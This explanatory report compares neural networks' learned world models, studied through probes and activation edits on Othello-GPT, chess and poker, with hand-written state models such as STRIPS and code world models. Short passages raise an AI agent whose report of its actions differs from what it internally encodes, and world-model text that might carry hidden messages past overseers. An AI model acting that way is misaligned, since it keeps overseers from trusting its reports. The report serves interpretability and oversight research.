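# Reading Internal World Models in Neural Networks versus Explicit Hand-Built State Models

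## Two ways for a machine to keep track of a world

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation, inside or alongside a system, of the state of the system's world and, in the fuller sense of the term, of how that state changes. A chess program needs one to keep track of the pieces, and a driverless car needs one to keep track of a cyclist hidden behind a van. Engineers can provide such a model in two ways. They can write it as named variables and rules that update them, so that anyone who reads the code can look up what the system has recorded. Or they can train a neural network on examples and let it develop whatever tracking the task requires, in the form of unlabelled numbers.

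A hand-built model is easy to inspect, but it may be wrong or leave out something that matters. A model learned by a neural network can be part of what produces the system's behaviour, but people have to decode it before they can inspect it, and the decoding can mislead them.

### One move in Othello

The state of a world is the set of facts about it at one moment that determine what can happen next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook on systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards, calls this requirement by its usual name, the Markov property. It means that once the present state and the action are known, the earlier history does not improve a prediction of what happens next.

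The board game Othello is a compact example. Two players, Black and White, place discs on a board of 64 squares. The standard notation, described in the introductory text *Rules and notation*, labels the columns A to H from left to right and the rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. Black starts with discs on D5 and E4, and White with discs on D4 and E5. Black moves first and, under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, may begin on C4, D3, E6 or F5. If Black plays D3, the white disc on D4 lies between black discs on D3 and D5, so it turns black.

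```
        before D3                 after D3
    A B C D E F G H           A B C D E F G H
3   . . . . . . . .       3   . . . B . . . .
4   . . . W B . . .       4   . . . B B . . .
5   . . . B W . . .       5   . . . B W . . .
```

A program can store the position as an array of 64 cells, with 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square, plus one more variable for the player to move. Black's opening move at D3 changes three of those 65 values. D3 goes from 0 to 1, D4 goes from −1 to 1, and the turn passes to White.

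The rule behind the change is the transition function. It takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns the next state, $s' = T(s, a)$. If the world involves chance, as in a card game, it returns a probability for each possible next state. For Othello, the function fits in a few lines of code. The program checks all eight directions from the square just filled and flips each unbroken run of one or more opposing discs between that square and another disc of the mover's colour. From D3, only the line through D4 qualifies, since E4 is already black and the other six neighbouring squares are empty. A move that flips nothing is illegal, and a player with no legal move forfeits the turn.

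The array and the flipping rule together form a written state model, which has named state variables and a transition function expressed in rules or code. The model is "hand-built" if a person wrote it, but an AI can also write one. In either case, anyone can look up the colour of D4.

Deciding what belongs in the state takes some care, even in games. A photograph of a chessboard does not show whether a king may still castle or how often the position has already occurred, and both affect what can happen next. Silver, Hubert and colleagues therefore gave their chess program separate inputs for these facts (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In poker or traffic, part of the state is hidden, and a system has to infer it from what it has observed so far.

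A planner is a procedure that uses a transition function to look ahead before selecting an action. It tries D3 on a copy of the board, then a White reply, then a Black answer, and compares the positions that different sequences of moves lead to. Each simulated sequence is a rollout, in which every predicted state is the input to the next prediction. (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for a run in the real environment.) A small error can therefore spread to later steps. After D3, White has three legal replies: C3, C5 and E3. If a faulty transition function left D4 white, the next step of the rollout would drop C3 from that list and add the illegal moves D2, D6 and F4.

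### The same move inside a network

A neural network can handle the same game without being given a board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It belongs to the same family as the networks behind chatbots and processes a game like a sentence. Each move is a token from a vocabulary of 60, because players can fill 60 squares once the four central discs are in place. After Black's opening, the only input is the token for D3. The token carries no coordinates, and nothing in the untrained network marks D3 and D4 as neighbours.

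A network of this kind is a stack of layers, each doing arithmetic on the output of the layer below. Training sets the weights, the multipliers the layers apply, which then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers each layer computes for a particular input, so they differ from one game to the next. Othello-GPT first replaces the token for D3 with a vector of 512 numbers. Eight layers rework that vector in turn, mixing in information from any earlier moves, and a final step converts the result into 60 scores, one for each square where the next move might be. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the actual next move in the recorded game and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

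*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studies a version trained on games of randomly chosen legal moves. The ideal output for that version after D3 gives C3, C5 and E3 a probability of one third each.

A game transcript lists the moves in order but not the discs they flip, so the input does not show that D4 flipped. The legality of White's reply on C3 depends on D4 being black, and a human reader has to replay the game to recover the position. The vocabulary also has no token for a forfeited turn, so counting tokens is not enough to determine whose turn it is.

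If the network computes something equivalent to the board, the result is somewhere in its activations, but no cell is marked D4 and one number may not correspond to one square. Such a representation is a learned state, or latent state, which training produces without anyone supplying labels for it. Researchers usually try to read it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact, such as the colour of D4, from the activations. The programmer of the 64-cell array decides what each cell means before the program runs, whereas people have to look for meaning in a network's activations afterwards, and there may be none to find.

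### Four designs

A range of designs falls between the labelled array and the unlabelled vector, and many systems combine the two. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, makes the usual distinction between model-based methods, which plan with a transition function, and model-free methods, which learn directly from observations how good positions and moves are. A model-based method can take its transition function from the rules of the game or learn it.

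AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built for chess, shogi and Go, uses written rules to keep track of the game. Its planner applies them to generate the position after each candidate move, detect the end of a game and score the result. A trained network receives the position as a stack of grids, one for each type of piece, and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the final outcome.

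MuZero, also from the company DeepMind, has no written rules for its planner to apply. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three learned functions instead:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns past observations $o$ into a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward $r$. The prediction function $f$ estimates from each hidden state which moves are promising, $p$, and the expected outcome, $v$. The planner therefore searches over states in an encoding the network has learned for itself. Training rewards accurate predictions of $p$, $v$ and $r$ and places no other constraint on the hidden state, which need not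 match the real state or even contain enough information to reconstruct the board. A MuZero-style rollout of the Othello opening would go from one vector to another, and neither would have an entry set aside for square D4.

Othello-GPT has no planner and no separate component for the rules. It is trained to predict a legal next move, whereas AlphaZero is trained to win. Any board state Othello-GPT represents internally is a by-product of learning to predict moves.

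A fourth design also uses written rules, but a language model writes them. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a large language model a description of a game and records of some sample play, and had it write a Python program that simulates the game. An ordinary planner then searches with this program, which they call a code world model. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a function named `apply_action` returns the state after a move, `get_legal_actions` lists the available moves, and three more return the player to act, the payoffs and what each player can observe. Given Othello's opening position and the move D3, a correct `apply_action` would return the array with D4 turned black, and a person could read the code to see how it produced that result.

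### State, rule and decision

"Reading the world model" of such a system may mean reading its current state, the rule by which that state changes, or the decision the system bases on them. The designs differ in which of these an observer can see.

| Design | Current state | Rule of change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Written: the board position | Written: the rules of the game | Search, with a learned network as guide |
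| MuZero | Learned: a hidden vector | Learned: the dynamics function | Search, with a learned network as guide |
| Othello-GPT | Learned, if present, in the activations | No designated component | A score for each square as the next move |
| Code world model | Written: variables in a program | Written: functions in a program | Search over the program |

Having access to one column does not give an observer access to the next. An observer can inspect AlphaZero's board and rules in full and still not know why it prefers one move to another, because the preference comes from learned weights and a search through many positions. Similarly, a probe that recovers the Othello board after every move would not show how the network gets from one board to the next, or whether the board affects the network's output scores.

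In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) therefore limit their definition to the representation of the state and leave the effects of actions to later work. They also do not infer a world model from good performance alone. A program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that the table has a model of the game.

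### What people mean by "world model"

Disputes over whether a system "has a world model" often mix several meanings of the phrase. Psychologists use the related term "mental model" for the small-scale picture of reality that a person uses to anticipate events. In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the effects of actions, and designers know where it is because they either supplied it or built a module to learn it. In work on sequence predictors such as Othello-GPT, the phrase refers to a representation that may have formed in a network without anyone designing a place for it. Most arguments about what language models understand involve this last sense.

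Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo are also called world models, because their clips appear to obey physical laws and stay consistent over time. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) treats whether a generator internally tracks distinct states and the transitions between them as a separate question. A generator could produce a convincing clip of an Othello game in which D4 turns black without holding any record of the board. The paper sets aside some other models called world models on similar grounds, including those that generate playable game worlds or three-dimensional scenes.

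The labels "explicit" and "code world model" can also be confusing. Oh calls a world model "explicit" when it has a transition function that a planner can query, even if that function is a trained network. MuZero is explicit in this sense, though no person can read its learned state. "Code World Model" is also the name of a 32-billion-parameter language model that Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team released with *CWM* (2025). It is a network trained on records of running programs to simulate code step by step, whereas the code world models of Lehrach and colleagues are themselves programs.

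### Why safety researchers want to read the state

A system's internal picture of its situation may differ from what its outputs suggest. In Othello, if Black had begun on C4 instead of D3, the board would be a mirror image of the one above, but White's legal replies would be the same three squares, C3, C5 and E3. A network that proposes exactly those squares after D3 is correct, but its activations could encode the right board, the mirror image or no board at all. The two boards can lead to different legal moves a move later. If White replies on C3, Black may play B3 in the game that began with D3 but not in the game that began with C4.

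Outside a board game, the later move can do harm. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network might keep a simplified floor plan and the robot's position on it. If that position drifted from the real one, the robot's movements could look sensible until it came to a staircase. The same problem is more serious for an AI agent with access to a company's servers, since its report of what it has done may not match what its activations encode. A written state would be easier to check, but it can also be wrong. For example, a program may list D4 as black because a camera misread the disc. If a network chooses the actions, even an accurate written state kept alongside it may have no effect on the choice.

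## The case for reading the state a network has learned

People who favour reading the learned state worry that a written one may have no effect on the network's choices. They argue that if a network already tracks its world well enough to act in it, the state worth inspecting is the one in its activations, and a second, written state can only match it or mislead readers. Reading the learned state also doesn't reduce performance, because a probe works on a copy of the activations and leaves the network's outputs unchanged. And since nobody has to decide beforehand what the state may contain, a network can track things that no designer would have listed.

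All of this assumes that a network trained only to predict sequences builds a state. Sceptics hold that it learns only surface statistics, meaning correlations between tokens that reflect nothing of the process behind them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reply that the training task does not determine how the network performs it. If keeping track of some fact improves the predictions, training rewards keeping track of it. They point to "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples and then abruptly begins to handle unseen ones, typically while its internal complexity falls. They also set out a strict standard for representation, drawn from recent philosophical work. Under this standard, a pattern in the activations that correlates with something, such as the board, represents it only if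 the pattern also plays a causal part in the network's behaviour concerning that thing and helps explain why the behaviour succeeds.

### What Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves

Li and colleagues trained two main versions of Othello-GPT. The synthetic version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the championship version from a pool of about 140,000 games between human players. They then checked, at every turn of games the network had not seen, whether its top-scoring next move was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

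A network could do this by storing move sequences. To test that, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens on C4, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. On these games, which the network could not have stored, its error rate was 0.02%. Some of their boards can also be reached through other move orders and so may have appeared in training, but a network that recognised those boards from a new sequence of moves would already be representing boards.

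Checking only whether the top-scoring move is legal is a lenient test. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the synthetic version assigns to all illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but climbs to 7.1% by move 58.

Li and colleagues looked for the board state by training probes on the activations of each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. It did poorly, but a nonlinear probe, which has one extra layer between the activations and the output, did far better.

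| Network | Illegal top moves | Lowest linear probe error | Lowest nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained row is the baseline. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about the input moves, enough for a probe to classify about three-quarters of the squares correctly. Training the network barely improved the linear probe's accuracy, but it cut the nonlinear probe's error by a factor of about fifteen in the synthetic version.

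### Editing the board

An accurate probe might be picking up a by-product that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations and watched the predicted moves. They would take a game in progress, choose one square, say F6, and aim for a board $B'$ on which that disc was black instead of white. Then they adjusted the activations $x$ step by step until the probe reported $B'$:

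$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. This is how a network is usually trained, except that the activations change and the weights stay fixed. After a single edit, the next layer still had access to information from before the edit and tended to turn the disc back, so they repeated the edit at each later layer.

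If the network uses the board, its predictions should now be the legal moves on $B'$. The number of errors in each case is the number of legal moves missing from the predictions plus the number of illegal moves included. The first version of the paper reports an average of 0.22 errors across 1,000 cases after editing, compared with 2.23 without editing.

In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can produce, the average number of errors fell from 1.76 to 0.18. This is the most persuasive result in the paper. No sequence in the training data leads to such a board, so the network's predictions followed from the edited squares and cannot have come from matching the position to a remembered sequence.

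The same technique can show what a particular move depends on. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. In the network trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect from training on strategic play.

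### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probe still needed explaining. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, distrusted the more powerful tools because a nonlinear probe can do some of the computing itself, and an elaborate edit can push a network into states unlike any it normally enters. He guessed that networks store features as directions, so that adding a fixed vector to the activations turns a feature up or down. Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample. Nanda reports that the researcher Chris Olah had predicted beforehand that the underlying code was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the paper, thought it was truly nonlinear.

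In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped. This led him to the answer that the network represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. That makes sense because the network predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for each side.

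In the opening from the previous section, the disc on D4 is black after Black plays D3. White is to move, so D4 is "yours", meaning it belongs to the opponent. If White replies on C3, D4 turns white, but Black is now to move, so D4 is still "yours". The disc on D3 stays black and changes from "yours" to "mine".

A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Let $m = 1$ if a disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t = 1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. With black as $1$ and white as $-1$, the colour of the disc is

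$$c = t \times m$$

A linear probe can add $t$ and $m$ but cannot multiply them. Over a whole game, the direction for "mine" corresponds to black about half the time and white the other half, so the two cancel out. A nonlinear probe can multiply $t$ and $m$, and Nanda suspects the original probe learned to do this.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg measured the difference. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% for linear probes for black, white and empty. The old nonlinear probe reached 98.7%. Editing became much simpler as well. To make D4 "mine", they added the probe's vector for that label at each layer:

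$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_{\text{D4, mine}}$$

Over 1,000 cases, this edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the step-by-step method and 2.72 with no edit. The activations also carry a linear record of which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that record for one disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses that record too.

Two later papers tested how much the mine-and-yours probe proves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well one could guess the board by knowing only who placed each disc and ignoring every flip. This baseline gets 80% of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe scored only 74% in Garg's test, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine-and-yours probe scored 99% against a comparable baseline of 81%, closing 92% of the gap to a perfect score. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*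 (2025) tested whether the network stores the board twice. The researchers erased the directions used by a 99.4% accurate probe and trained a second probe on what was left. It scored 33%, no better than picking one of three labels at random, which indicates that the layer they tested held no second linear copy of the board.

The board represented inside Othello-GPT does not fully explain its moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from around move 30, the network increasingly settles on the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. With few empty squares left, a shortcut may be enough to find those moves. Editing the internal board still works at that stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the board. Reading the board late in a game therefore reveals one cause of the move, but perhaps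 not the only one.

Some evidence suggests that the activations reflect the rules as well as the position. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to separate legal moves from illegal ones and to distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc would flip, and playing out of turn. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of violations and uses only how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results don't show that the network applies the rules in the form the probes suggest, and Cao and colleagues leave the editing experiment for later work.

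### How small a network can be

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained networks with one to eight layers and different numbers of attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier moves. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from it roughly as well as from the first layer of the full-sized network, where the probe was about 91% accurate.

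Hazineh and colleagues took a position with two possible next moves, fed the network one of them, and altered the activations at a single layer to encode the board that the other would have produced. If the network uses the encoded board, its scores for the following move should shift to match the altered board. The scores shifted this way in a network with four layers and one head, much as in the full-sized network, but not in the one-layer network.

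In the full-sized network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move, although the probe was close to its most accurate there. The network has apparently finished using the board by that depth, but its activations still encode it. A probe can therefore score well on a network that never uses the board, or on a layer where the network no longer uses it.

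### Chess, and something nobody listed

The Othello edits had worked only on the version trained on random games, which left open whether a network needs artificial data to form a usable representation of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few human Othello games, and turned to chess, where he could download 16 million real games. His networks read the move list one character at a time, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character.

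The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, every one had left the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying old games. A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of 12 pieces (six kinds in two colours) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

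For the editing test, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's vector for that pawn from the activations, without changing the text of the game. He then sampled moves and checked them on a board without the pawn. Across 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the moves were legal, compared with 40.5% without the edit, when the network usually output a move for the missing piece. The edit was less precise than in Othello. In his example, removing the C2 pawn also made the network's record of the other pawns less clear.

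Estimating the players' skill also helps a network trained on real games predict moves, because strong and weak players choose differently. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 Elo from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. He also computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the network's average activations over 2,000 games by weak players from its average over 2,000 games by strong players.

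Adding such a vector helped most on boards scrambled by 20 random moves, where it raised the win rate against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%, possibly because a scrambled opening resembles beginners' play and the network therefore predicts more beginners' moves. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it lowered the win rate to 11.9%.

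A hand-built chess state would have no variable for the players' strength, because the rules don't depend on it. Karvonen found an estimate of it in a network's learned state, which is the best concrete support for the claim that learned states contain things designers would leave out. However, he could find the estimate because he thought to look for it and had the players' ratings to train a probe with.

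### Poker and hidden cards

In Othello and chess, the moves so far determine the whole position. In poker they do not, and the most a player can have is a belief state, a probability for each possible arrangement of the hidden cards. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, explain why a sequence predictor should need one. Write $h$ for the history so far, $z$ for the hidden facts and $x$ for the next token. Then

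$$P(x \mid h) = \sum_z P(x \mid z, h)\,P(z \mid h)$$

The last factor is the belief state. A network that predicted the next token perfectly would have to carry any information about the belief state that affects the prediction.

Researchers trained a network modelled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pair, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe about 98%. Identifying the rank involves no uncertainty, because it follows directly from the player's own cards and the shared ones. The nonlinear probe's estimates of the player's chance of winning with the opponents' cards hidden had a correlation of 0.59 with values from simulation, which accounts for roughly a third of the variation.

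This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the board games. Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network and no editing experiment. Both readings are strongest in the earliest layers, where a nonlinear probe may be computing the answer directly from the cards. Their simulated hands also contained too few straights and flushes to test those hand types. The result is consistent with networks learning belief states, but also with a network that only keeps a good record of the visible cards.

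### Ruthenis's argument for reading only the world model

Nanda warns against extending the Othello result too quickly, because the game is far simpler than the world, the network probably has more capacity than the task needs, and there is a correct board to check against. The alignment writer Thane Ruthenis (2023) nevertheless argued for the most ambitious version of the programme in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. Ruthenis holds that the ability to fully read and edit the world model of an artificial general intelligence would be enough for robust alignment (building an AI that reliably pursues what its makers intend), even if people could see nothing of its plans or values.

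Training usually rewards something easy to measure that only roughly tracks the abstract thing people care about. A decoded world model would contain a variable for the abstract thing itself, and developers could train towards that. They might retrain the existing AI on the new target, or keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, which would avoid inheriting any bad goals the old one had formed. With a better theory of agency, they could even write the search procedure by hand. The target could be corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction) or the faithful interpretation of instructions, rather than "human values", which may be too confused to pin down.

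Ruthenis gives two main reasons for thinking the world model is the easiest part to decode. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient concepts are largely a feature of the world and not of the mind that uses them. Different learners should then converge on similar concepts, and people should be able to recognise an AI's concept of a tree. The second is that when two complex, specialised systems work together, Ruthenis expects a channel with a stable format to form between them. A planner and a great many learned habits all use the world model's concepts, so those concepts should share a format, whereas the habits need not be orderly inside. Anyone who worked out the shared format could decode the whole world model at once instead of one concept at a time.

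The Othello board offers a small test of the idea of a shared format. The usual linear probes use 192 separate vectors, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these come from a smaller set of parts. Their probe has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label, and turns the activations into a matrix $B$ that ties squares to labels. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

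$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

This reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the separate vectors, and swapping one label for another in $B$ changed the predicted moves almost without error. The format also carries over between variants of Othello to some extent. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied networks trained on more than one variant. They could edit a network's representation of the board in one variant with a probe trained on another, almost as well as with a probe trained on that variant.

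Both results favour Ruthenis, though one would most expect them on an Othello board, since its 64 squares are all of the same kind. They also provide little evidence about the further claim that the world model forms a separate part of the AI. Ruthenis argues that the world model must become unified once an AI plans across domains. For example, an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them can use the argument to predict their moves, but only if it pools what it has learned from both.

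Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from language models of the time counted against this premise. Researchers had used an editing method called ROME to change a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model placed the tower in Rome when asked about the tower, but did not mention it when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects this is partly because researchers had failed to find the unified model and partly because one forms only in more capable systems. Neither explanation is easy to test on existing systems, which makes this the weakest of the premises.

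Ruthenis also distinguishes a store of concepts from a "simulation engine" that runs imagined scenarios, and is less sure that people could read the engine. In this report's terms, the argument supports reading the state better than it supports reading the transition function.

One commenter noted that the same world can be divided into concepts in many ways, so an AI may contain several rough versions of a human concept or none, depending on how it was trained. Finding good goals in the model would then require control over how it learns, and reading alone would not be "all we need". Ruthenis accepted that an AI learns only the levels of abstraction it has a use for, and that "human values" might be muddled in this way, but expected targets such as corrigibility to be more definite. If they were not, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the post assumes, would be false. Another commenter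 pointed out that even a strong form of the hypothesis doesn't guarantee everything the argument requires. The concept must have a natural form, the AI must learn that form faithfully, and people must be able to understand it. That seems likely for trees and dogs but much less likely for corrigibility.

Another objection was that two agents with the same picture of the world can want opposite things. Ruthenis replied that this misreads the proposal, which accepts that knowing what a paperclip is does not make anyone want paperclips. The plan is to use the decoded concepts to build an agent that cares about the right ones. This reply works for the routes that discard the old decision-maker, but it is less reassuring for the route that retrains it, because the old goals would remain somewhere in the part that nobody can read.

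One commenter suggested avoiding the decoding problem by requiring an AI built around a language model to keep its world model in ordinary language, equations and executable code. Ruthenis had considered this and expected it to fail because the text would drift towards wordings and connections that people could not follow, might carry hidden messages, and could grow to terabytes. Consulting it would also be far too slow if every step needed a full run of the language model. This last objection applies to a world model written in prose, but it applies less to the programs of Lehrach and colleagues, which a planner can run without calling the language model at each step.

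## The case for writing the state model as code or rules

A program that keeps its state in named variables needs no decoding. As *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) points out, people can also edit such a model, run it with little compute and check it against data. The same starting state and actions always give the same result, so people can replay any run exactly. These advantages hold only if the names in the program mean what they appear to mean.

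When a planner chooses its moves by searching only through states that the program generates, the written state affects its choices. Changing D4 in the program changes the search, so researchers don't need an editing experiment to show that the state matters. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" call for checking an AI's plans against a written model for much the same reason.

### Planners with hand-written rules

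Hand-built state models go back to the early decades of AI research. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot that moves around and pushes boxes. Nilsson and Fikes used "world model" to mean a set of logical statements about one moment, which later writers call a state. They observed that a matrix or a list is usually enough for a game, but a robot needs a large number of facts about objects, open spaces and boundaries.

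STRIPS describes each action by its name, a precondition and two lists of effects. The delete list holds the statements that stop being true, and the add list holds those that become true. Most planners now read these descriptions in some version of PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that rival planners could compete on the same problems. In PDDL, the STRIPS action for pushing a box looks like this:

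```
(:action push
  :parameters   (?u ?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (at ?u ?x) (robot-at ?x))
  :effect       (and (not (at ?u ?x)) (not (robot-at ?x))
                     (at ?u ?y) (robot-at ?y)))
```

The question marks introduce placeholders. The robot can push object *u* from *x* to *y* only if both are at *x*, and afterwards both are at *y*.

In the paper's example, the robot starts at place a, box B at b and box C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. STRIPS compares the current state with the goal and searches for actions whose add lists would reduce the difference. One such action is pushing C away from c, which requires the robot to be at c, so the plan begins with a move there. STRIPS leaves C's destination open at first, then sets it to b because the robot must be at b to push B.

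```
                    robot    B    C
start                 a      b    c
goto(a, c)            c      b    c
push(C, c, b)         b      b    b
push(B, b, k)         k      k    b
```

Anyone can check this plan line by line against the two action descriptions, without knowing anything about how the planner found it.

The description of `goto` does not mention the boxes. An earlier planner by Cordell Green needed an explicit rule that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and it might have to prove this again after every step. Researchers call this the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with it by assuming that whatever an action does not mention stays the same. This greatly reduces the computation needed for search, but whoever writes the model must list everything an action changes. If someone adds an action for moving a cart and forgets to list the boxes on it, the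 model will still place the boxes where the cart used to be. Nilsson and Fikes had to handle a version of this problem. A statement that two boxes are next to each other follows from their positions, so STRIPS has to record that dependence and drop the statement when either box moves.

In PDDL, a domain description lists the possible actions, and a separate problem description gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. One planner can therefore work on any domain written in the language. Later versions added actions that take time, effects that occur with a given probability, and quantities such as fuel. Someone still had to write the domain, which *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* calls an onerous task. Language models offer a way to avoid that work.

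### From rules and sample games to a program

*Code World Model* (2026) traces this idea to systems such as WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a Python program describing its environment and revises the program as it interacts. Lehrach and colleagues extended the method to two-player games with hidden information.

Their agent first plays a few games with random moves and records the states, observations, rewards and legal moves. It gives five of these records and the rules in plain English to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, which writes the game as deterministic Python functions, including one that detects the end of the game. The code treats dice rolls and card deals as moves by an extra "chance" player, so a recorded game can be replayed exactly.

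The first draft is often wrong, so the agent turns each recorded transition into tests of whether the program returns the recorded next state, observation and reward, accepts the recorded move as legal, and runs without crashing. When a test fails, the agent sends the error report to the language model and asks for a repair. It keeps a tree of drafts and chooses the next one to repair partly at random, favouring drafts that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It stops when a draft passes every test or after 500 calls to the language model. Connect Four took two calls on average, and backgammon took 17.

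The planner then uses the finished program for Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move it runs 1,000 simulations, spending more of them on moves that have turned out well so far, and it usually scores a new position by playing it out at random ten times. For two of the games, it uses a scoring function that the language model wrote. The researchers had no correct scores to test such a function against, so they generated several and picked one by tournament.

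If the planner uses random games for scoring, no trained network takes part in choosing a move. A person could in principle trace every number behind a decision back to readable code, whereas AlphaZero's choices depend partly on learned weights. Explaining in a sentence why 1,000 simulations favoured one move is still harder than replaying them. Lehrach and colleagues also trained a small network to play by practising inside the program, which avoids the slow search. But this makes the choice of move depend on unreadable weights again, and the network generally lost to the planner in games without hidden information.

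### How well the programs played

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent on ten games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them. Its opponents were a player that moves at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and an identical planner using the game's true code. The results below cover the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, across 100 matches in each seat.

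| Game | Wins against Gemini, moving first / second | Of these, Gemini forfeited | Wins against planner with true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100% / 100% | 100 / 100 | 8% / 7% |
| Connect Four | 100% / 100% | 2 / 1 | 69% / 28% |
| Noughts and crosses | 5% / 0%, otherwise draws | 0 / 0 | All draws |
| Generalised noughts and crosses (new) | 89% / 93% | 0 / 0 | 88% / 37% |
| Generalised chess (new) | 100% / 100% | 92 / 97 | 18% / 49% |
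| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 91% / 75% | 16 / 0 | 6% / 11%, mostly draws |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 35% / 33% | 16 / 0 | 20% / 31% |

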